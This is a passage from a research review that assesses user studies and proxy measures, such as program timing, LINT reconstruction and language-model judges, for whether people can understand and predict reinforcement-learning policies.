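The pictures didn't reliably help people predict the next target. Results varied widely from one decision to the next, and no group improved over time. At three decisions, people who saw both kinds of picture were the least accurate of the four groups, and people who saw neither were the most accurate. Some participants who saw both tried to consider all the information and missed a simpler explanation, such as the agent attacking the enemy with the lowest health. The group that saw both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

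The prediction task was harder here than in the driving experiment. Participants predicted each action before seeing its explanation, so they could use only what they had learned from earlier decisions, while Tambwekar's readers had the car's complete rules in front of them. This may explain much of the difference in results, so the two experiments don't show that trees are better than pictures for prediction. Still, it seems sensible to give people an agent's rules, if they are available, when they have to predict its actions.

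At four of the 14 decisions, at least 75% of people with no explanation predicted correctly. Anderson and colleagues suggest providing explanations on demand, so people can get help with a puzzling decision without reading about obvious ones.

### A tree with unnamed features

The Ms. Pac-Man trees described earlier test features that have numbers instead of meaningful names. In October 2025, Qian and Zhao reported a study that tested such a tree on 30 people with training in reinforcement learning. The 2026 paper by Qian and colleagues, which shares two authors with the earlier one, reports a study of 50 people. In both studies, people worked out the tree's action in four game states, then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

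Qian and colleagues chart the answers, times and trust ratings, but give no accuracy figure in their text. They still conclude that their method preserves "human comprehensibility and trust".

The questions also don't match the 2026 tree, which Qian and colleagues say they based them on. That tree first tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, but the questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, so a reader couldn't complete even the first test. Those values fit the October 2025 tree, which tests features 12, 4 and 2 along one of its paths. In the second question, for example, they are 6,892.513, 765.015 and 6,187.522. All three are below that tree's thresholds, so the answer is action 7. Qian and Zhao use the same path as their worked example.

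The 50 participants therefore probably read the older tree, in which case the study doesn't test the trees that the 2026 paper proposes. The older method fitted trees to a small number of states near the boundaries between actions, while the new one uses all the states that the network visits. It is also unclear whether the 50 participants include the earlier 30.

Even with the right questions, the 2026 trees would pose another problem. Qian and colleagues cut them to three levels to fit them on the page, but the reported fidelity and game scores are for the full trees. A reader could understand the short tree perfectly and still be wrong about how the full tree plays.

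Neither study compared the tree with another format or with no explanation, so it would take a different experiment to test Qian and Zhao's claim that their approach substantially improves human understanding.

### Sentences from a language model

Language models can turn trees and formulas into fluent English, but the English may include claims that the original explanation doesn't support. Qian and colleagues used one to describe their policies, instructing it to trace the path through the tree and translate the numbers into a reason that fits the game.

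For one Ms. Pac-Man state, the model correctly reported that feature 13 was above its threshold and features 7 and 11 were below theirs. It then wrote that the agent regards this as a "high-certainty scenario". It based this on the network having taken action 7 in 99.7% of the 76,141 recorded states at that point in the tree. This figure measures how uniform the recorded actions were, not how certain the network was about any of them. It would be just as high if the network had chosen action 7 by a tiny margin every time. The description also never mentions a ghost or a pellet.

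Another description leaves out a weakness in the formula it explains. Qian and colleagues fitted a formula that turns the features into a single number and rounds it to choose an action. It earned only 64.3% of the network's score in the game. For one state the result is 6.76, which rounds to action 7, and the language model explains this as a balance between the features. But action numbers are only labels, so action 7 isn't a compromise between actions 6 and 8. Qian and colleagues point out this flaw when they discuss another game, but someone who read only the generated description would have no reason to suspect it.

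Terra and colleagues check generated text more directly. They have a language model describe when an agent takes each action, then convert the description into rules that a computer can run. Even the rules from the more detailed descriptions failed to match the network's action in about a fifth of recorded states. This test doesn't measure whether a reader would notice the mismatches.

Their check is valuable because it can find errors that good writing hides. It would probably miss a false claim about certainty, since such a claim doesn't specify an action and so wouldn't change the rules. A person would still need to check those claims against the evidence.

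### Matching the format to the reader

The evidence best supports a small tree for people with computer science experience who need to predict an agent's next action. A program may also suit them, though it did worse than the tree in the driving experiment and other readers often found it discouraging. For people with little experience, simple indented text is a reasonable first choice. They may predict no better with it than with a tree, but they are more likely to find it useful, which matters because people may abandon an explanation they don't find useful.

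Reward bars seem better suited to someone who wants to know what an agent is trying to achieve, such as a developer looking for mistaken expectations. People need an explanation of a robot team as a whole, because they can't reliably piece one together from separate charts.

The war-game experiment suggests that showing every format at once could overwhelm people. A designer could instead show a householder a few lines of text about the heat pump and provide the full tree on request. This should work for small policies. The driving tree had at most four levels, but nobody in these studies had to use a diagram as large as the power grid's 199-node tree. A complete drawing or English description of that tree could be too long to read.

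## How often are claims of interpretability tested on people?

Most papers that call a method interpretable don't report asking anyone outside the team to use it. Five research groups have counted how many do, and their figures range from none to about a third. The figures differ mainly because the groups looked at different sets of papers and identified tests differently.

### The 0.7% figure

The largest count comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They worked with a professional librarian for three months to design searches of Scopus, a large database of research papers, and narrowed the results in three steps:

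- 18,254 papers had a term such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning" in the title or abstract.
- 253 of these also had a phrase such as "human evaluation", "user test" or "end-user feedback" there.
- 128 of the 253 reported some kind of human study. Another 109 did not, and 16 were off topic.

Three people with a background in the field scored each of the 253 papers. 128 is 0.7% of 18,254. Suh expected 30% or 40%, according to an article from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works.

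The 0.7% is a minimum, because nobody read the other 18,001 papers. The search would miss an abstract that mentioned only a "user study", since "study" was not on the list of words that could follow "user". It would also miss a study described only in the body of a paper. If just 3% of the unread papers contained a human study, the total would be about 670 and the rate 3.7%. The paper's title, which puts the share below 1%, therefore claims more than the method can support.

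The large denominator also lowers the figure. Suh and colleagues excluded reviews, but the 18,254 papers probably still include philosophical arguments and other work that offers no new explanation to test.

They also conclude that fewer than 8 in every 1,000 papers that don't mention humans provide evidence from a human test. This doesn't follow, because all 128 studies came from papers that did mention human testing, and they have no data on papers that didn't.

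Suh and colleagues point out that even if their search missed nine out of ten studies, the rate would be only 7%. This is a good defence of their general conclusion, and other searches suggest they did miss many studies. *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 explainable-AI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. If all 607 were among the same 18,254 papers, the rate would be 3.3%, although the two teams may have searched different places. An earlier survey, *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), found 97 papers with human evaluations from a five-year period and still called such evaluations rather sparse.

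The abstracts of the 253 papers the team read all used words associated with human testing, yet 46% of the relevant papers contained no human study. Some of those abstracts may not have been meant to suggest one, since "human feedback" can refer to the data that trained a system. Eleven of the 253 papers cited a 2017 article by Tim Miller and colleagues that criticised the lack of human testing. Six of the eleven included a human study, about the same rate as for the rest.

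### Counts of smaller groups

The other four counts cover fewer papers.

| Count | Papers | Group | Share with a test on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 | Explainable AI in general | at least 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 | Three machine-learning conferences, 2023–2025 | 11% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 | New methods at twelve conferences, 2014–2020 | about 20% |
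| Wells and Bednarz | 25 | Reinforcement learning, 2017–2019 | 32% |
| Siu and colleagues | 25 | Temporal logic, 2012–2022 | 0% |

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviews 312 papers that introduced a new explanation method. The papers came from twelve major conferences and had words such as "explain" or "interpret" in their titles. One in five evaluated the method with users. One in three relied entirely on anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked reasonable. The rest, a little under half, used another kind of evaluation without users, such as a computed measure.

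This 20% is a much better guide than the 0.7% to how often researchers test a new method on people when they first publish it, because every paper in the group had a method to test and somebody read each one. Nauta and colleagues didn't read appendices, so they may have missed a few user studies.

*Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers. According to the model's answers, 11% of the papers claimed to include a user study. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 22. That is a small check for a figure as low as 11%, which a modest number of false positives or missed studies could change a lot. The same procedure gave about 19% for a computer-vision conference and 20% for a language-processing conference,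 both from much smaller samples.

The two larger conference counts, 20% and the later 11%, come from groups of papers too different to show whether testing on people declined. Nauta and colleagues covered more kinds of conference and included only papers with a new method. The later group also contains many papers on mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal workings of neural networks and often isn't meant to produce something for users.

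### The counts closest to control policies

The most relevant figure for control policies comes from Wells and Bednarz (2021), in *Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning*. They searched four digital libraries for "reinforcement learning" together with terms such as "explainable" and "visualization". From 520 results they kept 20 papers, then added five that those papers cited. They report that 17 of the 25 had no test with users. (They also name nine papers that involved participants, so one of those may not have met their standard for a test.)

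Most of the remaining third, the papers with participants, studied something other than readable versions of a policy, such as heat maps over a game screen or a robot's messages to its human teammates. Wells and Bednarz place ten papers in the category of policy summarization, including Hayes and Shah's question-answering method and the racing programs of Verma and colleagues. They mention participants for only one of the ten. One of the others proposed a framework without building anything, so there was nothing to test yet.

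The exception was a study by Madumal and colleagues, in which 120 people watched an agent play StarCraft II and explain its actions, then predicted what it would do next. Participants understood the agent significantly better with explanations than without them, but didn't trust it significantly more. Wells and Bednarz note that nobody had yet tested how well users could understand the "human readable source code" that Verma and colleagues produced.

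All 25 papers date from 2017 to 2019, so the count can't show whether practice has improved. Several teams have since run experiments with readers, including the experiments on the highway-driving tree and the robot teams, but some policy papers from 2026 still base claims of interpretability on size alone.

The best figure for policies stated in temporal logic comes from Siu and colleagues. They searched the Web of Science database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that combined "temporal logic" with "interpretable", "explainable" or "transparency". The 38 results included the 25 papers mentioned earlier, which called temporal logic interpretable without testing the claim. The claim counted as tested only if the paper reported an experiment in which people other than its authors interpreted the specifications its method produced.

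Siu and colleagues also checked whether the papers supported their claims with earlier research on people. Twenty-two cited no suitable work from the social sciences. Three cited some but did not use it in designing their methods.

None of the 25 papers tested its claims of interpretability on people. The true rate among similar papers is probably low, but the sample is too small to show how low, and some papers outside it may include such tests. If 10% of all similar papers did, a random sample of 25 would still contain none about 7% of the time.

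Suh and colleagues' much larger search may provide little evidence about either group, because it required a term such as "explainable AI" and would miss a paper that described only an "interpretable policy". It would even miss the capture-the-flag experiment led by Siu, one of Suh's co-authors, because the paper's abstract mentions a "human experiment" and "human-interpretable" specifications but uses none of the required terms.

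### Reasons for leaving out a test

Suh and colleagues list several reasons that papers gave for not running a human study. They don't report how many papers gave each reason, so we can't tell which is most common.

Some authors say that their method needs no experiment because it is explainable by design. When a decision tree controls a machine directly, the explanation is indeed faithful, since the tree's rules are the ones the machine follows. But this is as true of a tree with 1,800 nodes as of one with three, so it doesn't show that an operator can use the rules to predict the next action.

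The usual definition makes this gap easy to overlook. Moshkovitz and colleagues define interpretable models as ones whose decision logic is explicit by design and "constrained to human-scale complexity". Anyone can check whether a model's logic is explicit by looking at it, but whether its complexity is on a human scale depends on what people can do with it. Authors who call a model interpretable by design are therefore assuming the result of a test on people. This problem could affect much of the field, since about half of the 617 papers claim to focus mainly on models that are interpretable by design.

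Other authors support their claims of interpretability with data from people, for example by training the system on human decisions or comparing its output with human labels. Suppose an engineer trains a heat pump's controller on records of how householders set their thermostats. The controller might heat the house much as they would, but a decision tree that reproduces its behaviour could still be too large for any of them to follow. Agreement with human choices shows that the output is familiar, but not that people can understand the rule behind it.

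One team in Wells and Bednarz's review both used human data and tested the result on people. Ehsan and colleagues asked people playing the video game Frogger to explain each move, then trained a network to produce similar reasons for an agent's moves. In their user studies, people rated the generated reasons above random ones and about as highly as reasons prepared by a person. These ratings provide evidence of how people judge the generated reasons, which the human data alone could not provide, but they don't show that anyone could predict the agent.

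A few papers involved experts in designing the method but ran no formal evaluation with them or anyone else. Involving experts makes the explanation more likely to use the right concepts. But people who helped build a tool already know what each part means, so a successful trial with them is weak evidence that a colleague seeing it for the first time would understand it. Wells and Bednarz raise this concern about DQNViz, a tool for visualising how an agent learns to play the video game Breakout. Its developers tested it only with deep-learning experts who had helped create it.

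Suh and colleagues add that experts can be greatly overconfident about explanations they helped to create, and cite the capture-the-flag experiment. That experiment doesn't quite support the point, because its experts, though overconfident, came from outside research groups and had no part in writing the specifications.

Many papers imply, and some state, that an explanation is intuitively obvious because it is concise or in plain language. This assumes both that shorter or plainer statements are easier to use and that the particular statement is easy enough for its intended readers. The experiments with alien rules and temporal logic only partly support the first assumption. Even where shorter is better, the second still needs evidence. For example, a tree of 100 nodes may be easier to use than one of 1,000 but still too hard for an operator with ten seconds to act.

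Nauta and colleagues report a more principled objection to human testing, raised in several earlier papers. People asked to judge an explanation may favour a simple one that matches their expectations over one that describes the system correctly. Experimenters can avoid this danger by asking people to predict what the machine will do, rather than which explanation seems right, and comparing the predictions with what it does.

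Cost is another common reason. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that machine-learning researchers may avoid user studies because they are slow and expensive.

None of these counts gives full credit to a paper that relies on someone else's experiment, although relying on one can be reasonable. A team that produces a three-level driving tree could cite Tambwekar and colleagues' experiment, but would need to show that its readers, task and tree are similar to those in the experiment. The same experiment would not support claims about the power-grid tree well, because that tree is much deeper and has a different kind of reader.

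### Work that doesn't need a reader test

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that researchers have been developing explanation methods before deciding what the methods are for. Of the papers they counted, 77% propose a new method and only 11% claim to define interpretability or explainability formally. They also surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods, mostly in academia. Only 12% had used a user study to check whether their explanations were correct, and 44% said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality.

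They want researchers to define what an explanation is for and who will use it, to make claims that an experiment could refute, and to check that the explanation is faithful. They also want a concrete application and, where possible, an evaluation with people in the intended setting. Their survey shows why reported usefulness is weak evidence. About three-quarters of respondents said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly, although many had no good way to tell whether the explanations were correct.

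They mainly criticize methods that claim to be useful to developers, users or others with a stake in the system. They exempt research on the internals of models whose main purpose is to advance scientific understanding. Suh and colleagues make a similar allowance for work that uses explanations to discover scientific principles, because specialists can check those principles directly.

The exemption makes sense, but it depends on the claim as well as the method. Suppose a physicist extracts a formula from a network that balances a pole, to find out whether the network has learned to damp its own movements. She can check the formula against the network's behaviour and the laws of mechanics, and testing it on volunteers would not make the finding more secure. If she also claims that technicians can use the formula to predict the network's mistakes, she needs evidence about technicians to support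 that claim.

### Untested claims and false claims

We can't infer from a low rate of testing how many claims are false. Some methods have done well when tested on people, including Madumal and colleagues' explanations and Boggess and colleagues' summaries of robot teams. Others, such as the specifications in the capture-the-flag experiment, have done badly. These results come from the minority of methods chosen for testing, so we can't use them to estimate the success rate of the rest.

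Suh and colleagues compare releasing an untested explanation with selling a drug that hasn't been through clinical trials. An untested drug may work, and there may be good biological reasons to expect it to, but the lack of a trial is a reason not to rely on it yet, especially if mistakes would be serious.

Many claims of interpretability are also too vague for one bad result to refute. According to Siu and colleagues, people who work on formal logic seem to call a specification interpretable when most or all of its numbers have a stated meaning. Sometimes they also seem to require that it not be too large, without stating a limit. The capture-the-flag result is strong evidence against relying on people to validate a robot's plans with such specifications, but not against using the specifications for easier tasks, such as checking one recorded run.

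Siu and colleagues recommend that researchers stop claiming that formal specifications are inherently interpretable to people. Researchers who can't run a study could still make a narrower claim. The developers of the power-grid tree, for instance, could report its size and add that no operator has yet tried to use it.

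## Can computed measures or language models replace human judges?

A program can already count how often a surrogate agrees with a policy, or prove that a policy never takes a certain action in certain situations, without anyone having to read the surrogate or the policy. But there is no good evidence yet that a computed measure or a language model can predict how well people will use a statement of a policy. The two most detailed proposals for doing this with policies included no new experiments on readers.

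### The case for leaving people out

The simplest argument for replacing human judges is cost. Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) paid participants in their *XAI-Arena* study about £15.60 an hour to rate explanations. Kohler and colleagues produced about 40,000 small policies for the experiment described below. If ten people each spent ten minutes on every policy at the same hourly pay, the study would take about 67,000 hours and cost over £1 million. Readers who know both programming and the task would probably cost more. Cost is a weaker reason to avoid human judges when there are only a handful of policies. The 48 participants in the *XAI-Arena* study earned £312 in total.

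Results also depend on who takes part. *XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a set of standard tests for explanations of reinforcement learning, uses only computed measures because testers with different skills may reach different conclusions. But a designer needs to know if an explanation helps engineers and confuses householders, and a computed measure hides that difference by giving the same number for both groups.

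A more serious objection, mentioned earlier, is that people may prefer an explanation that matches their expectations to a faithful one. Xiong and colleagues take this point from Herman's *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017). Herman calls an explanation *descriptive* if it is as faithful to the model as its format allows, and *persuasive* if it gives up some fidelity to suit the user. Persuasion in this sense includes ordinary simplification, such as cutting a tree from 40 levels to 10. Herman worries that researchers will copy whichever methods score best with people, without knowing whether those methods are clearer or just more agreeable. This is plausible, but Herman doesn't test it.

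*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language-processing software, goes further and argues that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because they wouldn't need the explanation if they already understood the model. It also rejects users' success at a task as evidence that an explanation is faithful. For example, a householder who believes that a heat pump responds to a cold room might predict its behavior correctly on most days, even if the network controlling it responds to the time of day.

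This is a good reason to measure fidelity by computer, but that measurement doesn't show whether the householder can use the explanation. Herman suggests that researchers first produce the most faithful explanation they can and check it by computer, then simplify it and test the simpler version on people. They could also measure how much the simplification reduced fidelity.

### Checks that need no reader

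Measuring fidelity is harder when an explanation gives reasons instead of actions. Xiong and colleagues compared seven methods that rate how much each input matters to an agent's choice. Two of their tests blank out inputs and check whether the agent still picks the same action. Two others add a little random noise to inputs and measure how much the agent's output changes. In each pair, one test alters the inputs the method rated important and the other alters the unimportant ones.

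For a simulated lunar lander, the TabularSHAP method came first in both blanking tests and fifth in both noise tests. The results were reversed for TabularLIME. Xiong and colleagues, who developed TabularSHAP, attribute its average results in the noise tests to the uncertainty that noise introduces. They may be right, but a researcher who used only one pair of tests would have reached a conclusion that depended on which pair it was. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a similar problem with explanations of language models. Conclusions from computed measures of faithfulness can vary across tasks and models, and which measures to believe remains an open question.

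The case for formal verification is stronger. In an example from Kohler and colleagues, an engineer asks whether a policy would ever push a lander downwards when it is close to the ground, and a program called a solver searches for a state in which it would. If the solver proves that no such state exists, nobody has to understand the policy to rely on the answer. People still have to choose the right questions, and Kohler and colleagues call designing queries that cover every risk an open problem.

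### Timing a program instead of a reader

Kohler and colleagues wanted to compare different kinds of policy, such as trees and small neural networks, without asking anyone to read them. They used two measures, one for each sense of Lipton's simulatability. The time a computer takes to choose an action stands for the effort of following one decision, and the size of the policy in bytes stands for the effort of reading all of it. Their procedure had four steps:

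1. They took neural networks that already performed well on 16 tasks, including simple control exercises, simulated walking robots and Atari games.
2. They trained smaller policies to imitate each network. These were linear formulas, decision trees, trees whose tests combine several inputs, and small neural networks, in 15 types and sizes altogether. Repeated runs with different imitation procedures gave about 40,000 policies, of which 35,000 were for the simple control exercises.
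3. They rewrote the policies they wanted to compare as plain Python programs, with every operation written out and carried out in sequence.
4. They ran the programs on the same processors and recorded the average time per decision and the size in bytes.

The third step matters because software libraries use shortcuts to carry out many operations at once. When Kohler and colleagues skipped the rewriting, policies of the same kind got almost the same scores even when one had far more parameters than another.

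Which kind of policy did best depended on the measure and the task. Trees were faster than neural networks because the computer follows only one path through a tree, but a network could take up fewer bytes than a tree with a similar number of parameters. A small network gave the best balance of reward and simplicity for the lunar lander, while a tree did so for the video game Pong. None of the small policies reached the target score in Seaquest, where the state contains 180 numbers.

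These results are useful to someone who wants small, fast policies, but they have several weaknesses as evidence about human readers. A computer running Python takes about as long to multiply two numbers as to compare them, but most people find it much harder to multiply 30.830 by 0.0137 than to see which is larger. The computer is also just as fast when an input has no meaningful name, like the numbered features in the Ms. Pac-Man trees. Because the measured time is an average over the states the policy visits, a complicated branch for rare emergencies hardly affects it.

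The size measure has a similar problem with names. If the byte count covers the program's text, replacing "s[0]" with "indoor_temperature" makes the policy larger, though most readers would find the new name clearer.

### Agreement with user studies

Kohler and colleagues say that their method leads to "similar conclusions as user studies", but they didn't run a new user study. They compare their results with earlier claims that a tree's size affects how interpretable people find it, and that trees are easier to understand than models built from equations. They also cite Lipton's point that a compact network can be easier to understand than a very deep tree.

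The earlier work that they cite as user studies concerns classifiers, which sort cases into categories, and it isn't clear that all of it involved experiments. For example, the abstract of *Performance of Classification Models from a User Perspective*, by Martens, Vanthienen and colleagues, describes a framework for assessing classifiers, a review of existing measures and a new measure of whether a model is justifiable, but no experiment with readers. Lipton's point rests on argument rather than experiment.

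Better evidence exists for classifiers. In the 2011 study mentioned earlier, *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, Huysmans and colleagues tested how well several formats suited people who needed an interpretable classifier. They also warn that comprehensibility depends on the user's experience and prior knowledge, neither of which affects processing time. Kohler and colleagues don't compare their measures with the study's results.

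Comparing a measure with such studies can rule it out if it gets the broadest comparisons wrong, as the timings did before Kohler and colleagues rewrote the policies. But even perfect agreement would be no reason to prefer time or bytes to a simple count of nodes, which would also distinguish large trees from small ones. It also would not show that either measure can pick the easier of two trees of similar size, which is the choice a designer is more likely to face.

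The comparison was also hard to fail, because most results would have agreed with either the studies or Lipton. Trees did better on time, which agrees with the studies, and networks sometimes did better on size, which agrees with Lipton. However, Lipton was writing about reading a whole model, which is what the size measure is meant to represent.

Kohler and colleagues also found that larger networks took much longer to verify, and they treat this as further validation of their measures. They timed 500 random queries for each task and counted only those where the solver proved that no matching state existed. The result shows that their measures also track the computing time needed for verification. It would support a claim about human readers only if verification time were known to predict how people perform.

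### Rebuilding a program from its description

A language model at least processes the text that a person would read. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) used this idea to develop a score called LINT in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*. They reasoned that a program is probably interpretable if one model can explain it in ordinary language and another can rebuild it from that explanation alone.

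The procedure uses GPT-4 in three roles. The *explainer* receives the program and a description of its programming language. It is instructed to write a high-level explanation for someone who doesn't know programming, without jargon or a line-by-line description of the code. The *verifier* checks the explanation for jargon and programming keywords, and the explainer tries again if there are any. The *reconstructor* then receives the explanation and the description of the language, but not the original program, and writes five new programs. The score is the similarity between the original program's behaviour and that of the closest of the five. LINT is the average of these scores over a group of programs.

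(Kohler and colleagues describe this method as measuring a language model's perplexity, which is a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text. LINT actually compares what the two programs do.)

Bashir and colleagues tested LINT on programs that they or others had deliberately made hard to read. They first compared ten ordinary C programs, for jobs such as sorting a list and finding prime numbers, with ten programs for the same jobs that had won the International Obfuscated C Code Contest, where programmers compete to write baffling code. All the ordinary programs scored 1 and all the obfuscated ones scored 0. For one obfuscated program, the explanation used the phrase "greater than normal" for the items the program marks, without defining it.

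A measure could pass that test and still be too crude to compare two reasonably clear programs. In a second test, Bashir and colleagues used policies for MicroRTS, a strategy game in which players gather resources and build armies. They added lines of code that had no effect on a policy's behaviour, then calculated how often the rebuilt policy chose the same action as the original.

| Policies | Original | Some useless lines | More useless lines |
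|---|---|---|---|
| 20 written by a program | 94.5% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| 10 written by people | 98% | 92% | 85% |

The scores fell as expected, to 73.2% for the most cluttered policies. But when Bashir and colleagues compared each computer-written policy with another picked at random from the same 20, the two chose the same action 73.3% of the time. By this measure, the explanations of the most cluttered policies were no more helpful than a random pick from the same group. Anyone who uses LINT needs a baseline like this to interpret a score.

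The experiment shows that clutter makes programs harder for GPT-4 to explain and rebuild. Bashir and colleagues assume that the cluttered programs are also harder for people. This is very likely, but the experiment didn't test it, and nothing else connects the score to human readers. Most disputes about interpretability concern less obvious cases, such as whether to name a concept or spell it out.

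### How a model differs from a reader

Bashir and colleagues warn that a language model may know more about strategy games than a beginner who wants to learn from the policy. The model could then rebuild a program from hints that would mean little to the beginner. One of their examples may show this. The original policy has units attack any enemy in range, while the explanation says that some units "remain idle" as guards. The rebuilt policy includes the correct attack command, perhaps because the model also had a description of the game's programming language. A player with only the explanation might picture the guards standing still.

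A language model may also fail on a policy that an engineer would have no trouble with, if the policy is written in a specialised language that the engineer uses every day but that was rare in the model's training data.

A model can also pass information along without conveying understanding. The explainer is allowed to use numbers, so its explanation of the Mountain Car policy could state in plain English the nine numbers in the policy's three formulas. The reconstructor could then copy them into a program that behaves identically. The policy would get a perfect score, although the formulas tell most readers little about the car's strategy.

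Length also affects people and models differently. Some of the students who tested PolicyExplainer gave up on long written answers, whereas a language model will process any answer that fits within its input limit. A newer model might also rebuild the obfuscated C programs that GPT-4 could not. The programs' scores would then rise from 0 to 1, even though the programs would be no easier for people to understand.

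Bashir and colleagues accept that user studies should remain the gold standard, and recommend LINT as an inexpensive aid during development. They advise against training a system to maximise the score, because the explainer might learn to pass on the program in a form that people can't read.

### Language models as judges

Other researchers have asked language models to judge explanations directly and compared the models' answers with people's. The two comparisons below concern classifiers, so they are only indirect evidence about policies.

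*Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested people and language models on both ratings and performance. The 38 human participants, mostly researchers and students, saw the measurements of an iris flower and had to say which of two species it was. They were also shown a list of how much each measurement had influenced a neural network's prediction, some similar flowers, or no explanation. They then rated the explanation, or the lack of one, on five qualities. Two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral, did the same tasks 38 times each.

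The people and both models gave lower ratings when there was no explanation. When there was one, the models' ratings for understandability didn't differ significantly from people's. But on each of the other four qualities, including usefulness and trustworthiness, at least one model's ratings differed significantly from people's.

The models were worse substitutes for people on performance. Both models' accuracy differed significantly from people's in all three conditions. Having an explanation also affected people's accuracy but not GPT-4o's, so a researcher who used GPT-4o as a simulated reader would have concluded that the explanations made no difference. GPT-4o may not have needed any help because the iris data are a standard teaching example. Yuan and colleagues had a similar problem when they tested people on familiar health indicators.

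Running a model 38 times is also not the same as testing 38 different readers. The test statistic for GPT-4o's accuracy (F = 1.00) is what you would get if 113 of its 114 scores were identical. Repeated answers from one model mostly show how consistent that model is, and can't show how many people would struggle with an explanation. Wang and colleagues conclude that language models can't yet replace human judges, though both models they tested are now old.

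Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues asked a newer model, GPT-5.4, to rate explanations from the viewpoint of a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user. It rated eight qualities, including clarity, faithfulness and how well the explanation would help someone act. To check the ratings, the 48 participants rated explanations of whether a telephone customer was likely to leave. The main comparison covered four written explanations and all eight qualities, which gave 32 pairs of average ratings. The model's ratings correlated fairly strongly with people's (0.693).

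The correlation across all 32 pairs is limited evidence that the model can help choose an explanation, because it could be high even if people and the model disagreed about which explanation was best. For example, both might rate every explanation high for clarity and low for helping someone act, but disagree about which was clearest. For clarity alone, the correlation was 0.389. For helping someone act, it was −0.894, so the model put the four explanations in nearly the opposite order to people. For simplicity and for transparency, it was 1. With only four explanations, none of these separate correlations is reliable.

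Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues also checked the model's faithfulness ratings for two of the explanation methods. They removed the inputs that the explanation marked as important and measured how much the prediction changed. The ratings had almost no correlation with this change (−0.127). The ratings were much more closely related to whether an explanation stayed the same after small changes to the input, but a stable explanation can still be wrong.

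The main comparison also averaged the model's ratings over all four roles, so it doesn't show whether a model told to answer as an end user gives the ratings that real end users would. Since the participants only rated the explanations, we don't know whether a high rating from the model would predict that people could use the explanation. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues present their system as a way to screen many explanations and decide which to study with people, not as a replacement for human evaluation.

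### Validating a proxy

A proxy measure would deserve trust if it predicted what people can do with policies that were not used to choose it. Suppose a researcher knows how accurately people predicted the actions of four policies, and tries 20 measures that are unrelated to readability and to each other. Each measure has a 1 in 24 chance of ranking the policies in the same order as people's accuracy, so the chance that at least one does is about 57%. The researcher should therefore choose a measure using one group of policies and test it, unchanged, on others.

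The measure should also be tested with new readers. If it was chosen to match the scores of computer science students, it may mostly reflect what those students find difficult. A developer who wants to use it for plant operators needs to check it against some plant operators' scores. It also needs checking on new types of task, because a measure that predicts how well people follow one decision may not predict how well they spot a dangerous rule.

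A useful proxy also has to make the comparisons that designers care about. A measure that only separates small trees from large networks could have a high overall correlation with human scores and still be useless for choosing between two trees. Researchers should therefore report separate results for pairs of policies of the same kind and similar size, showing how often the measure picks the one that people use better. They should also compare the measure with a simple count of nodes, because there is little reason to use a language model if counting works as well.

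Human scores vary by chance, so no proxy will predict them perfectly. Researchers could estimate a realistic target by testing the same policies on two similar groups of people and checking how well one group's scores predict the other's. If the groups agree on which of two policies is easier 80% of the time, a proxy that agrees with one group 75% of the time performs well.

A validated measure may stop predicting human judgments once designers optimize for it. For instance, a training method that rewards short computing times could produce fast policies that combine inputs in unfamiliar ways. The test policies should therefore include some that were designed to score well. If the measure relies on a language model, researchers should also repeat the test whenever they replace the model, because the new version may perform well on different policies.

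In the meantime, a team with thousands of candidate policies could use computed measures to narrow them down, then test the best few on people. It would be sensible to also test a few low-scoring policies picked at random, because otherwise the team couldn't tell whether the measure was rejecting policies that people find easy to use.

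## How can a user study show that people understand a policy?

An experimenter can ask people how well they understand a policy, or give them a problem that they can solve only if they understand it. Asking is easier, and many studies rely on it. But people are often wrong about how much they understand, so a study that collects only ratings can make a useless explanation look as good as a useful one.

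### Four explanations of Ms. Pac-Man

Mark Towers and colleagues compared ratings with performance in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man, each for a different goal:

- *Eat dots:* the agent earns 1 point for each dot.
- *Eat pills and ghosts:* it earns 1 point for each energy pill and 1 for each ghost it eats while the ghost is blue.
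- *Survive:* it earns half a point for every step it stays alive.
- *Lose a life:* it loses half a point for every step it stays alive, so it does best by dying quickly.

One hundred people took part online. For each question, they saw a game screen and an explanation of what one of the agents would do there, chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing, and rated their confidence. Everyone answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation:

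- a *video* of the agent playing from a similar position during training
- text and a chart of the *future rewards* the agent expected in each of the next 40 steps
- a sentence describing the agent's *next action*
- a *saliency map* of the parts of the screen that most influenced that action

Someone guessing would be right 25% of the time. People couldn't do better from the screens alone, because the researchers paired each of the 20 screens with all four agents, so 25% is a good estimate of how people would have done without an explanation.

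In the table, a "confident" answer is one that the participant marked as confident or very confident. Each kind of explanation received 400 answers.

| Explanation | Correct | Confident answers | Correct when confident | Reported understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.0% | 271 | 57% | 3.56 |
| Future rewards | 34.9% | 180 | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 220 | 28% | 3.50 |
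| Saliency map | 22.5% | 188 | 24% | 3.23 |

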